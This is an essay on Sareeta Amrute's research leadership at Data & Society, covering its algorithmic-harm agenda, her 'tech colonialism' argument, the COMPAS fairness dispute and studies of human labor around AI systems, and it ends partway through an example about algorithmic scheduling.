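# Sareeta Amrute's research leadership at Data &amp; Society on algorithmic harm and AI

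## The post of research director and the agenda from 2019 to 2021

Sareeta Amrute is an anthropologist who studies race, labor and class in the technology industry. From January 2019 to the late summer of 2021, Amrute was the first Director of Research at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-centric technology and automation. Amrute came from the anthropology department of the University of Washington and had published *Encoding Race, Encoding Class* (2016), a book about programmers from India who took short-term coding projects in Berlin. Amrute used their stories to examine how mental work relates to the bodies of the people who do it. The book won the 2017 Diana Forsythe Prize and a 2019 prize from the International Convention of Asian Studies, according to the institute's biographical page, *Sareeta Amrute*.

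### The institute and the new post

danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft who writes the name in lower case, founded Data & Society in 2013. It opened the next year with twelve fellows and a borrowed meeting room, and had grown to about fifty people by the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In its annual report for June 2018 to December 2019, Data & Society gave its core idea: technical fixes cannot solve the problems of governing the internet if they leave structural social problems alone. The institute's answer was to gather evidence, much of it from fieldwork and interviews, and carry it to people who make decisions. In those months its staff briefed the Congressional Progressive Caucus on algorithms and testified to the New York City Council about the city's task force on automated decisions.

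The institute's money came largely from foundations. Ford, Knight, MacArthur and the Siegel Family Endowment gave in 2018 and 2019, as did the National Science Foundation. The Partnership on AI, a consortium founded by large technology companies, is listed as a donor only for 2018. The Open Society Foundations and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation joined in 2019. The institute says it refuses funding that would compromise its independence.

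Data & Society (2018) announced Amrute's appointment on 5 December 2018, at the end of a round of strategic planning. Amrute was to mentor a growing research team, strengthen the "rigor and imagination" of its agenda, and decide how the institute should engage with outside collaborators. Data & Society's later notice, *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role*, describes the post as rotational, with a tenured senior academic serving for a limited period and bringing contacts from a new discipline.

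After two years in the job, Amrute gave a more practical account of it in *Criticism Inside, Alternatives Alongside* (2020), a webinar from the School of Social Sciences at the University of California, Irvine. Much of the work consisted of partnerships with groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Algorithmic Justice League, and of lending other organizations a venue and resources for events. Much of the rest was editing research so that it could reach readers outside the academy. The institute's main audiences were journalists, technology companies and policymakers. Amrute said that for companies, a published report was a sort of "calling card", and the more important work happened in meetings, mostly with people who ran daily operations or worked on ethics teams rather than with top executives. The researchers' advice competed with every other interest in the company.

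The interviewers also asked for Amrute's "theory of change", the phrase nonprofits use for how their work will improve the world. Amrute disliked the term. Anthropologists expect deliberate actions to have unintended consequences, and Amrute thought it was hubris to assume that a particular research program would necessarily end algorithmic bias.

### Four research tracks

An *algorithmic system* is software that ranks, predicts or decides, together with the people and organizations that build and run it. In ride-hailing, for example, the system includes both the app that assigns trips and the managers who set its rules. *Algorithmic harm* is damage to people or groups caused by how someone builds or uses such a system. *Affected communities* are the groups who live or work under an algorithmic system, usually without a say in its design, such as ride-hailing drivers or refugees who must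 give a fingerprint to receive aid.

In the 2018–2019 annual report the institute sorted its research into four tracks, each with its own questions:

- Media Manipulation and Disinformation: who games search engines, social media platforms and newsrooms, and what do they gain by it?
- AI on the Ground: what do AI systems do once organizations put them to use, and how should anyone assess and govern them?
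- Labor Futures: how is technology changing and destabilizing work, and what part do existing inequalities play?
- Health & Data: what unintended consequences follow from collecting health data, and would data-driven medicine treat people equitably?

Amrute inherited most of this agenda. The tracks in Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018*, which covers the year to May 2018, are nearly the same, though the AI track was then called Social Impacts of AI and the labor track had a longer title. The institute was also concerned with affected communities before she became research director. In the same report, it promised research questions "informed by the realities of those who may be adversely affected" by automated technologies. Its fellows for 2018–19, some of whom started before Amrute, included Mutale Nkonde and Jessie Daniels, who, with Darakhshan Mir, wrote a report urging technology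 companies to adopt "racial literacy" practices.

The subjects therefore stayed much the same. The change of direction appears to have concerned whose knowledge the research should start from, and it is clearest in two initiatives outside the tracks.

### #unsettle and the Race & Technology fellowship

The institute launched #unsettle with a symposium in May 2019, four months after Amrute arrived. The program's stated aim was to reorient research on "data-driven worlds" around Indigenous, Black, feminist and queer perspectives. Researchers could keep their existing topics, such as content moderation or warehouse labor, and approach them from these perspectives.

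Chan and Lara Guzmán's *#unsettle* (2020), an interview from April of that year, gives an idea of what this meant in practice. Rigoberto Lara Guzmán and Natalie Kerby of the institute questioned Anita Say Chan, a faculty fellow there who had done fieldwork in Peru. Chan described potters in Chulucanas, where the state had created a protected designation for local ceramics, much like the one for champagne, that was meant to safeguard a craft tradition. Most of the benefits went to workshops that were ready to fill export orders or willing to be remade for them, and officials treated the traditional potters as people in need of reform. Chan found that those potters understood global markets better than the average urban consumer in the United States. She concluded that technology researchers should see Silicon Valley as itself a province, whose assumptions often fail elsewhere. Google, for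 example, offered cloud services to Peruvian schools, most of which lacked a reliable internet connection.

Lara Guzmán and Amrute (2019) applied the same idea to scholarship in a short August pamphlet, *How to Cite Like a Badass Tech Feminist Scholar of Color*. They told researchers to check everything they write for missing women of color, to move Derrida and Foucault into the footnotes, and to credit the people they interview as theorists. The advice is easy to follow, which is a point in its favor, and it changes who gets credit for knowing about technology. A citation practice can't settle the much harder question of whether the advice also changes who has power over an algorithmic system.

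Data & Society's annual report doesn't credit anyone with leading #unsettle. Lara Guzmán seems the most likely candidate, having conducted the Chan interview and appeared in the pamphlet's author note, where Data & Society used the phrase "currently unsettling socio-technical worlds". Amrute co-wrote the pamphlet and borrowed the verb for a keynote that November, *Tech Colonialism Today* (2019), which argued that the habit of listing harms had "to be unsettled". This is good evidence of Amrute's sympathy with #unsettle and probably of influence, but not of leadership.

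Amrute's role in the fellowship is much clearer, because the institute wrote that she conceptualized it. The program itself was older. Each year Data & Society brought in university faculty to do research and work with its staff, and the fellows chosen for 2020–21 already leaned toward the study of race. Data & Society (2020) introduced Meredith D. Clark, who studied Black communities' use of Twitter, and Shaka McGlotten, whose project Black Data combined critical data studies with queer of color critique. Amrute praised the pair for their expertise in "journalism, artistic practice, activism, and Black Thought".

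Data & Society's next fellowship call made race and technology a condition of entry. The institute opened applications in October 2020, with a deadline of 16 December. Despite its title, the *Call for 2020-2021 Faculty Fellows* covered the year from September 2021. The institute sought two scholars of any discipline, at least two years past the doctorate, for ten months. Fellows would receive a stipend of $25,000 and up to $5,000 in project costs, and would give the institute at least two days a week. It discouraged applications from anyone who wanted to spend the year "head-down on an independent project".

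It also listed nine questions that a fellow might take up. Several are about harm, such as how algorithmic discrimination emerges or how health surveillance affects Black, Latinx and Indigenous populations. Others are about what affected communities have already worked out. One is what designers could learn from successful data storage and sharing led by vulnerable groups, and another is what Black, Latinx and Indigenous digital practices can teach about repurposing systems "for pleasure, community, and activism".

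The institute ended up with three fellows instead of two. They joined Amrute and the postdoctoral researcher Tiara Roxanne to look back on the year in a recorded conversation that Data & Society published in June 2022.

Chaz Arnett, a law professor at the University of Maryland and former public defender, proposed to study how criminal law shapes the relation between racial capitalism (the idea that capitalism depends on ranking people by race) and surveillance capitalism (profit from collecting data about people), according to Data & Society's profile *Chaz Arnett*. The sociologist Tamara K. Nopper helped conceive and organize workshops on research methods for studying the "datafied state". She was also a senior researcher in Labor Futures, one of the four tracks, according to Data & Society's *Tamara K. Nopper*. Murali Shanmugavelan worked on caste, and his fellowship produced a syllabus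 on caste and technology that Data & Society describes as the first of its kind.

Shanmugavelan's selection most suggests Amrute's influence. None of the nine questions mentions caste, but at the Irvine webinar, two days after applications closed, Amrute described having recently turned to thinking about caste and called it "a huge issue in the tech industry". Race remained a theme after Amrute's term as research director. Data & Society (2022) chose Lindsey D. Cameron and Christina N. Harrington as the next faculty fellows, under the heading "Race, Tech, and the State".

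### What a research director can take credit for

Not everything Data & Society published between 2019 and 2021 was Amrute's work. A research director sets direction and mentors researchers, but the researchers do the fieldwork and write the reports, and the findings are theirs.

Two of the highlights in the 2018–2019 annual report also came from work that began before the institute announced Amrute's appointment. Alex Rosenblat's *Uberland*, a book on Uber drivers, was published in October 2018. *AI in Context* examines the "human infrastructures" that AI needs on family farms and in grocery stores, and the institute had started a project on that subject by the spring of 2018. Amrute may have improved work that was already under way, but did not originate it.

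By Amrute's own account, a large part of the job was editing, making introductions and speaking up in the right meetings, none of which carries a byline. Amrute's influence on the reports could therefore be considerable and still be nearly impossible to trace from outside. Asked at Irvine how critical perspectives get into an organization, Amrute answered that this is "never accomplished by a single individual". Some of Amrute's own attempts had failed because the organization could not make sense of them or because they conflicted with what it needed to keep going. Funders were part of that limit. Amrute was trying to widen the prevailing idea of who counts as an expert, but said that funders wanted to fund "superstars" even when they gave money without restrictions, which made that idea hard to dislodge.

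The fellowship is the largest of the few projects that carry Amrute's name directly. Others are the pamphlet with Lara Guzmán and a special section of the journal *Catalyst* on computing in and from the South, which Amrute edited with Luis Felipe Murillo. The two editors also arranged an online event around the section. Data & Society listed Antônio Carlos as a participant and the main proponent of Mocambos, a Brazilian network that builds free-software data centers for Quilombola communities (settlements with roots in resistance to slavery) and other traditional communities. The Brazilian communities hosted the event on an independent video platform. Amrute recalled that it ran over time and wasn't slick, and that it showed how far institutions rely on polish to look professional.

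### Successors and later roles

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist from the University of California, Berkeley, who had written a book on internet cafés in Ghana, took over as Director of Research in August 2021 on a one-year rotation. The institute immediately began looking for someone to serve two or three years from the fall of 2022. In September 2024 it appointed Alice Marwick, a communication scholar and former fellow known for research on online disinformation (Data & Society, 2024). The job description had hardly changed since 2018 and still included strengthening the research agenda and mentoring the team.

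Amrute stayed on as principal researcher and ran the Race & Technology fellowship. In September 2021, Amrute began a fellowship from the Russell Sage Foundation, which supports social science, and planned to use it to study how Asian American and Asian immigrant organizations build solidarity with other racial justice groups.

Amrute then became founding director of the research program Trustworthy Infrastructures, which she introduced in an essay in the fall of 2022. Its researchers studied how communities build trust online and respond to technology that others impose on them. Early publications included essays by Roxanne on Indigenous approaches to digital infrastructure and by Joan Mukogosi on Black expertise in health data. A workshop in March 2024 led to the anthology *Trust Issues* (2025), by Amrute, Caplan and colleagues, in which Amrute argues that trust is a relation that people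 contest and transfer to new objects, not a quantity that rises or falls.

By the time the anthology appeared, Amrute had left the program's leadership; Maia Woluchem became its director in May 2024. Data & Society (2025) named Amrute an affiliate in March 2025, a status it reviews every year. Amrute is now an associate professor of strategic design and management at Parsons, The New School's design school in New York. According to The New School's faculty page, *Sareeta Amrute*, Amrute and Andrew Shea run a lab there on AI, ethics and creative labor.

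## Harm as a relation of power, and affected communities as sources of knowledge

*Tech Colonialism Today* is Amrute's fullest argument for changing whose knowledge research starts from. It was the opening keynote at the EPIC conference in Providence, Rhode Island, in November 2019. EPIC brings together ethnographers, many of whom study products and users for companies. Amrute asked them whether their own industry was colonial, and answered yes. Amrute uses the term *tech colonialism* to describe the technology industry's relation to people outside its centers of power.

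### The argument of the keynote

Amrute said that colonialism, at its simplest, means taking control of another territory or people and exploiting them economically, but she found that definition too narrow. Her main example was the East India Company, a trading firm that expanded through India with a private army from 1757 until the British government took direct control in 1858. The company also set out to learn everything about the country's people, plants, languages and politics, and its classifications later shaped independent India.

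From this history Amrute drew five features of a colonial relation and looked for each in the technology industry:

- It is hierarchical, because colonizers presume that they are superior. The data journalist Meredith Broussard describes a similar belief, "techno-chauvinism", among a small and fairly uniform group in Silicon Valley who think they are the best people to administer human life with algorithms.
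- It is extractive. Empires took precious metals, taxes and plantation crops, and today's hardware depends on mined minerals, including the rare earth metals that the historian Nathan Ensmenger has traced into devices.
- It is exploitative. Amrute cited Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri on microwork, small paid tasks on markets such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which keep workers apart and underpaid.
- Its consequences are uneven. Colonial subjects bore the risks of new technology while people in the imperial capitals played the inventors. Here Amrute cited facial recognition and COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.
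- It involves "malevolent paternalism": colonizers offer solutions for the good of the colonized, but don't accept them as full participants in finding those solutions.

Amrute treated the last two as a single premise, and the examples under it all concern uneven consequences. Better evidence of paternalism comes later in the keynote, from Lilly Irani's book *Chasing Innovation*. Irani followed designers developing a water filter in India. The designers found too much fluoride in the local water, and the villagers they interviewed cared a great deal about water quality. But fluoride was outside the project, so the designers had to keep improving a filter that already worked.

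Amrute concluded that the industry's relation to people outside its power is colonial. In the keynote, she identified these people as women; populations in the Global South; Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities in North America; and immigrants in Europe.

She then amended the theory of colonialism in three ways to fit the present. First, companies and states have become more entangled, so firms promise to protect personal data while profiting from markets in it. Second, the colonizing powers have changed. India, a former colony, now develops technologies for export, as do China and Israel, and governments can use some of these technologies to control their own populations. Third, the South no longer has a single location. Following the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff, Amrute described it as spread throughout the North, but insisted that particular places in the South were the first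 to find ways to cope with these relations and refuse them.

This differs from the "data colonialism" of Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who concentrate on the data that companies take from people in every country as they go online, register for state benefits or talk to friends. Amrute agreed that this matters, but thought that focusing on it too heavily hides the minerals and the particular position of former colonies and still-colonized peoples. For example, a student in Boston and a cobalt miner in Congo may both give up data through their phones, but the miner also digs up the cobalt used to make them.

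### Resemblance and descent

The five features establish only a resemblance to colonialism. A nineteenth-century coal company that owned its miners' houses could have all five: ranks, extraction, hard terms of work, danger underground with profits elsewhere, and an owner who built a chapel for the miners' own good. Most people would call that industrial capitalism, and it lacked the rule of one people over another under a law that fully protected only the rulers. Amrute's history of colonialism includes that kind of rule, but the list of features doesn't, and technology companies mostly don't exercise it.

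A stronger argument would be that today's arrangements grew out of colonial ones, and Amrute had sketched it in an earlier blog post about winning the Forsythe Prize. She wrote that the short-term visas technology companies use build on a long history of moving free and unfree workers to plantations and railroads, and that cloud computing relies on old military bunkers and railway lines. If she is right, the word "colonial" describes where these arrangements came from as well as what they look like. Someone would have to show this case by case. The argument seems promising for mining in former colonies and for outsourced programming in India, but it is much weaker for women as a single population, many of whom live in the old imperial capitals. The amendments add to the difficulty, because once the South is everywhere and former colonies count among the colonizers, it is hard to say which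 relation between a technology company and a less powerful group would not be colonial.

Amrute used the label because, if colonialism is a relationship and not a finished period of history, people can change it by acting together. But she later told Hom, in the student interview *AI and the Majority World*, that the term "decolonizing" comes from particular places and is tied to movements for sovereignty over stolen land. She pointed to Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's argument that decolonization is not a metaphor. By that standard, much of the keynote's advice on "decolonial thinking" at work, such as noticing what happens at the margins of one's tasks, falls well short of decolonization.

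In *Agency & Tech Colonialism*, a follow-up interview with Jennings for EPIC's website, Amrute acknowledged that institutions had already co-opted the word "decolonize", but she kept using it because it gave an opening to new voices. She also said she had begun #unsettle with Lara Guzmán. Her statement is better evidence of who started the program than anything in the institute's annual report.

### COMPAS and facial recognition as evidence

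Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica journalists compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years.

The keynote described COMPAS as doing "little better than a coin flip". ProPublica's own phrase, "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", is more favorable to COMPAS and closer to the numbers. Police rearrested 61% of the people whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk and 45% of the whole sample, so those ratings would have been right about 45% of the time if assigned at random. COMPAS did far worse on violent crime, where only 20% of its predictions came true. ProPublica's analysis supports the keynote's other statement, that Black defendants get higher scores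 whatever their past crimes. After adjusting for prior crimes, later arrests, age and gender, ProPublica found them 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

ProPublica's central finding concerned the kinds of mistake the score makes. These percentages come from its counts, with "higher risk" meaning a medium or high score:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
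| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labeled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Labeled low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The company rejected the charge of racial bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant argued that the journalists had used statistics that ignore the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. It also alleged technical errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded one error, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and didn't change the results.

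The company's main point is sound as arithmetic. Suppose a tool sorts two groups of 100 people, and in both groups 60% of those it labels high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low risk. Each label then carries the same chance of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration. In the first group, the tool labels 75 people high risk, of whom 45 reoffend and 30 don't. Another 20 people labeled low risk also don't reoffend, so the tool has wrongly flagged 30 of the 50 people who don't reoffend, or 60%. In the second group, it labels only 25 people high risk, of whom 15 reoffend and 10 don't. Another 60 people labeled low risk don't reoffend, so it has wrongly flagged 10 of 70, or 14%. The gap arises because 50 people reoffend in the first group and 30 in the second.

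*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) states that a calibrated tool must produce unequal error rates when the groups it judges reoffend at different rates. The paper therefore argues that equal false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness, but it doesn't conclude that COMPAS is fair. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, showing that a tool can keep its scores calibrated and still issue risk classifications with equal error rates. This method removed the imbalance when the researchers tried it on COMPAS, so the company can't fully excuse the imbalance by pointing to calibration.

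The COMPAS case supports the keynote's point about uneven consequences. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. However, ProPublica found that the score ranked defendants by risk with almost identical accuracy in the two groups.

Amrute's answers to Jennings suggest that this dispute is too narrow. The word "bias", she said, can imply that a system blind to race or gender would solve discrimination. The word also leaves out who decided which questions a machine should answer. In Broward County, the question was which defendants the police would arrest again, and arrests depend partly on where police look. The county could have asked instead what would help defendants stay out of jail. Neither ProPublica's error rates nor the company's reply concerns the choice between these questions.

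In the keynote, Amrute credited the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini with discussing facial recognition technologies that "cannot recognize melanin", which overstates their findings. Her list of works cites their project *Gender Shades*, whose 2018 study tested how often three companies' software correctly guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It didn't test whether software could identify individuals. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This large gap supports the point about uneven consequences, but even the worst program was right about roughly two darker-skinned women in three.

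### What a list of harms leaves out

Amrute thought research of this kind was important but incomplete. In the keynote's abstract, she wrote that listing harms and arguing for inclusion "frame populations as victims". In the talk, she worried that such research plays down what people in the Global South have contributed to computing and preserves the hope that computing will become a utopia once someone removes its faults. She also cited the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, who found that journalism about victimhood doesn't increase empathy for victims. She said that a similar truth "seems to hold" for writing about technology, which is a reasonable guess.

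Amrute spoke more plainly in a 2022 interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *Understanding Tech Ethics from the Ground Up with Sareeta Amrute*. She described David Nemer's research in Brazilian favelas, where residents need cell phones that don't quite work for them and spend much of their time taking them apart and remaking them. Outsiders tend to see such people as victims, or as people without technology. A researcher who records only the problems residents have with their phones will miss what they know about repair.

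The objection to inclusion is similar. Amrute (2022), in *Tech, Power, and Inequality in a Global Context*, said she wasn't against access but wanted to know its terms. Ranjit Singh, a researcher at Data & Society, gave Hom an example from Kenya, where digital lenders use people's social relations to judge their creditworthiness, then give borrowers access to credit at high interest rates.

The keynote's fourth premise is a list of harms, including prisoners wearing sensors, faces that software misreads and defendants with unfair scores. In each example, people only have things done to them. Amrute can answer that the problem lies in describing *only* negative effects, and the second half of the talk goes further. But she concludes before then that the industry is colonial, and she bases this largely on harms, so she depends on the research she wants to move beyond. She supports the claim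 that affected communities hold answers with a few examples, and she doesn't compare their solutions with anyone else's.

Those examples illustrate two ideas about how people act under power. One is *refusal*, which means declining to take part in something one knows to be harmful, and can extend to keeping some knowledge hidden. For example, Google employees resisted Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage. Google withdrew, though the Pentagon continued without it. Another example is Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network in New Zealand that works to keep the knowledge in Māori data under tribal control.

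*Counter-conduct*, a term from Michel Foucault, means staying inside a system and using what it provides for other ends. Amrute didn't use the term when she spoke to The Good Robot about supporters of India's farmers' protests, but her description fits it. They needed social media to get attention, but an activist toolkit that Greta Thunberg shared was poorly secured and, by Amrute's account, led to arrests in India. She concluded that organizers should put their members' safety ahead of the platforms' push to share everything.

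### Attunement and its limits

Most of the EPIC audience worked for companies, and Amrute had to explain in the keynote how they could notice a wrong that nobody had yet listed. Amrute proposed *attunement*, a practiced sensitivity to a situation that leads to critique and action. *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects*, Amrute's 2019 article in *Feminist Review*, presents attunement as a way for digital workers to train themselves to recognize ethical problems as they emerge.

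In the keynote, attunement begins because people's bodies and lives never quite fit the stories that powerful institutions tell about them, and the discomfort makes them notice things. They then criticize the situation, imagine another arrangement, put it into practice, and start again. Software that screens résumés can illustrate this cycle. Amrute's critique, as she told The Good Robot, is that it is biased because it learns from people who did well in the job before. She then imagined software that would pick out applicants with accents in their names, who now tend to drop out early, and ask a recruiter to look again. Putting this into practice would mean building it and watching what happens, which might well reveal a new problem.

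The people who write a list of rules decide in advance what counts as wrong, and an engineer checks the product against the list. This makes rules easy to enforce, but they are only as good as their writers' foresight, and Amrute had argued in her blog post that tests cannot predict what a technology will do once people use it. She didn't reject rules altogether. The same post offered three principles: coding is labor, technologies have unpredictable effects, and collecting data creates obligations to the people who supply it. In 2022 she said that policies are necessary because people can point to them when they want to hold someone accountable. Twitter, for example, banned hate speech based on caste but didn't add caste to its menu for reporting abuse until years later.

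Attunement works less well when two people sense different things. Suppose two engineers, Dalia and Marek, are building a system that uses fingerprints to give out food in a refugee camp. Dalia's parents lived for years without papers, and she is uneasy about a database that a hostile government could demand. Marek's relatives once went hungry because a clerk sold their places on a paper list, and he fears that without fingerprints this could happen again. Both are well attuned, and each has noticed a danger that a standard checklist might miss. By talking it over, they might find a design that addresses both dangers, such as storing the fingerprint on a card that the family keeps.

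But if the cards cost too much, attunement gives the engineers no way to weigh the database against the clerk. Dalia also can't use it to work out whether her unease fits this camp or comes mostly from her past. Repeating the cycle would help a little, since a trial could show whether rations go missing, but the government might demand the database ten years later. Amrute said that ethical practice should stay attuned to who gets to decide, participate and dissent, which is useful advice here because neither engineer has asked the refugees.

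### A primer from the majority world

Amrute's largest attempt to put such people's knowledge first came after her term as research director. *A Primer on AI in/from the Majority World*, a guided reading list she compiled with Singh and Lara Guzmán, includes more than 160 books, articles, podcasts, lectures and other works. Data & Society published it in September 2022. *Majority world* is the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam's term for the regions where most people live. The editors preferred the term to "developing world" or "Global South" because it defines a community by what it has rather than what it lacks. They use it to mean both a place and a standpoint from which to study technology anywhere.

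The Spanish edition, Amrute, Singh and Lara Guzmán (2022), in *Una guía para entender la inteligencia artificial (IA) en/desde el mundo mayoritario*, explains how the collection came about. It grew out of a conference panel and a workshop in October 2021, whose participants pooled their reading in a public online library. The editors added works from their own literature review and from eight collaborators, who met with them monthly. Among the eight were Paola Ricaurte Quijano, who writes on feminist and decolonial AI, and Murali Shanmugavelan, whose caste syllabus supplied the basis for one section. The editors sorted the works into twelve categories under three themes:

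- Ground realities, meaning what particular places and communities know: Indigenous protocols, Afro-modernities, anti-caste cultures, and AI seen from feminist and decolonial positions.
- Mediating structures, meaning the processes and histories that shape data systems: migration, labor, war machines and the legacies of development.
- Framing narratives, meaning the broad terms in which people usually analyze such systems: extraction, experimentation, surveillance and social protection.

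They suggest reading across the themes, for example by asking what Afro-modernities reveal about how development programs lead to extraction.

Two entries bear on the keynote. The editors list "Suspending Damage" (2009) under Indigenous protocols. In it, Eve Tuck asks communities to reconsider research that documents their pain in order to win redress. Tuck made the case against victimhood ten years before Amrute, and addressed it to the communities themselves. The editors list Mirca Madianou's "Technocolonialism", which appeared seven months before the keynote, under migration. Madianou studies digital innovation in aid to refugees and argues that it revives colonial relations of dependency. Because her argument covers a single, well-defined setting, it is less open to the charge of stretching the word "colonial" too far.

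The primer surveys other people's work and tests no claims of its own. Its editors call it a start and leave repair and redistribution to their readers. The library had grown to 666 entries by June 2023, when Amrute, Lara Guzmán and Singh ran a workshop where participants used the library to design a week of a university course (*AI in/from the Majority World*, 2023).

### Who speaks for a community

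Someone has to choose which works go on such a list and which refugees the two engineers should ask. A community's most visible representatives are often its most powerful members. The primer has this problem too. Its editors describe collaborators in South America, Asia, North America and Europe, but not Africa, although Afro-modernities is one of the twelve categories. Most of the works are in English, even in the Spanish edition. However, participants in the 2023 workshop were asked to look for gaps in representation.

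Amrute's texts acknowledge that power is also unequal within the majority world. She told The Good Robot that the majority world has its own power brokers as well as people with hardly any voice, and that critics should hold people to account there too. The primer's section on caste notes that caste oppression predates British rule and outlasted it, so colonial rule can't fully explain it. Lara Guzmán told Hom that the best-known decolonial theorists in Latin America were mostly men from elite classes, until feminists objected. Amrute's remedy is to keep asking whose perspective is missing, including in self-described feminist spaces.

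This is a good habit, but it has no end point, and a decision about the food system can't wait forever. It also doesn't settle what to do when the missing people arrive and disagree, or want a technology that Amrute would consider harmful. Te Mana Raraunga comes closest to an answer, because Māori tribes have their own authorities, which can claim a right to decide about data. Refugees from several countries who share a camp may have no such authority, and most people who receive a risk score don't have one. Someone would first have to build an institution that can speak for them and that they can overrule, which is harder than holding a public consultation.

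## Human work inside and under AI systems

Workers are one affected community that often has an institution to represent it, the labor union. Data & Society argues, in research from its AI on the Ground and Labor Futures tracks, that AI systems need human work to function and that employers use software to control workers. Amrute's fieldwork supports a third claim, that the technology industry sorts its own workforce by race. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a hospital tool might depend on nurses without controlling them, and a company that uses no AI could still give its dullest jobs to migrants.

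### The attendant behind the bananas

A Data & Society researcher once put a bunch of bananas on a supermarket's self-checkout scanner. The price appeared at once, and she took this for impressive machine vision. When an attendant came over to clear an error, the researcher praised the machine. The attendant laughed, because she had seen the bananas and typed in the code from her own workstation.

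Mateescu and Elish tell this story in *AI in Context* (2019) to introduce "human infrastructure", their term for the people needed for a system to work properly. In the winter and spring of 2018, they conducted 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation, at a farm machinery show in Louisville, Kentucky, and among unionized workers and managers at Los Angeles supermarkets. The institute published the study on 30 January 2019, in Amrute's first month as research director. The acknowledgments list her among the people who commented on drafts.

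The farmers in the study mostly grew crops such as corn and soybeans on family farms. Companies were selling them "precision agriculture", which uses data from sensors and satellite positioning to make decisions such as how much fertilizer each part of a field needs. To benefit, a farmer may have to rearrange barns so that sensors can read them, calibrate the equipment and learn to interpret the results. A farmer from Indiana would rather have been out in the fields but had found that time at the computer was worth more. Farmers get only about one trial a year, and the weather changes between trials, so it is hard to tell whether a better harvest came from the software. Large farms can absorb a failed experiment more easily than small ones.

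At a Los Angeles supermarket, Mateescu and Elish watched Lisa, who had worked in groceries for 24 years, supervise the self-checkout machines. Shoppers who got stuck rarely asked for help. They froze, so Lisa had to read their body language and step in, often just to point out the "Credit" button. She hated working the side with six machines because six was about as many as she could keep moving. Another cashier, Luis, unjammed the cash dispensers, although this wasn't in his job description.

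This is good evidence that the machines needed people, but weaker evidence about AI, because self-checkout doesn't use machine learning. Mateescu and Elish acknowledge this, but define AI loosely enough to include self-checkout.

They also conclude that such technologies have generally not replaced human labor, and here I would want numbers that the study doesn't have.

They point out that the number of cashiers in the United States has risen, and compare this with what happened after cash machines arrived, when each bank branch needed fewer tellers but banks opened more branches. A national total can rise in this way while individual stores cut hours. One cashier told them that management had reduced the staff at the front when self-checkout arrived. Suppose six machines and one attendant serve as many shoppers as three cashiers did. The store still needs human work, but from one person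 instead of three, however hard that person works.

### Nurses and the sepsis alarm

*Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 study by Elish and Watkins, describes what happened when a hospital emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, a tool that uses deep learning to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to diagnose early. A team at Duke University's health system in North Carolina built the tool. According to Sendak, a team member, the team dates to 2016.

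Rapid response nurses monitored the tool and passed its warnings to doctors, which upset the usual order in which doctors direct nurses. The news article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes how Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner, met indifference and sometimes suspicion. When doctors asked why the software had flagged a particular patient, she had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that the nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules to work out when and how to approach doctors. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", which means mending the working relationships that a new technology breaks.

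PS News (2023) describes the research as a two-year study. An early round of Elish's fieldwork at Duke consisted of about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation. Elish also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) with the tool's developers, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues. Her closeness to the project gave her unusual access, but it makes her a less independent judge of whether the tool was worth the trouble.

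The study also had no comparison hospital where nurses received the same alerts but did no repair work, so it can't show how much difference the nurses' repair work made. The basic claim is still hard to doubt, because a warning can't help a patient if doctors ignore it.

Elish told MIT Sloan that people at Duke respected the nurses' autonomy and let them improvise. The cashiers, by contrast, had almost no say in which machines they worked with, and their stores received targets for the share of shoppers using self-checkout. This kind of extra work can be a recognized skill or an unpaid burden, and which one it becomes seems to depend a lot on how much control workers have over the tool. But nurses and cashiers also differ in pay and professional standing, so the comparison can't show that control is the cause.

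All these systems are older and narrower than today's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent may leave people with different work, such as specifying the task and checking the result. The studies give researchers good reason to look for that work, but no way to estimate how much of it there will be.

### How software manages a waiter

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Acas, Britain's workplace advice service, traces the phrase to a 2015 paper on Uber and Lyft by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues. Acas also quotes the definition that Mateescu and Nguyen gave in a February 2019 Data & Society explainer.

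The explainer describes how practices from ride-hailing apps spread to ordinary jobs in shops, hotels and delivery. Extracts in P2P Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* list the usual features of algorithmic management: heavy data collection, rapid responses to the data, at least partly automated decisions, customer ratings or other metrics in place of a manager's judgment, and nudges or penalties that steer behavior.

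In an invented example, Tomás waits tables at a restaurant chain. His manager used to write the schedule and knew that he had a class on Tuesday evenings. Then the chain buys software that predicts how busy each evening will be and assigns shifts to match. The software schedules him on Tuesdays. The manager is sympathetic but can't change the schedule.

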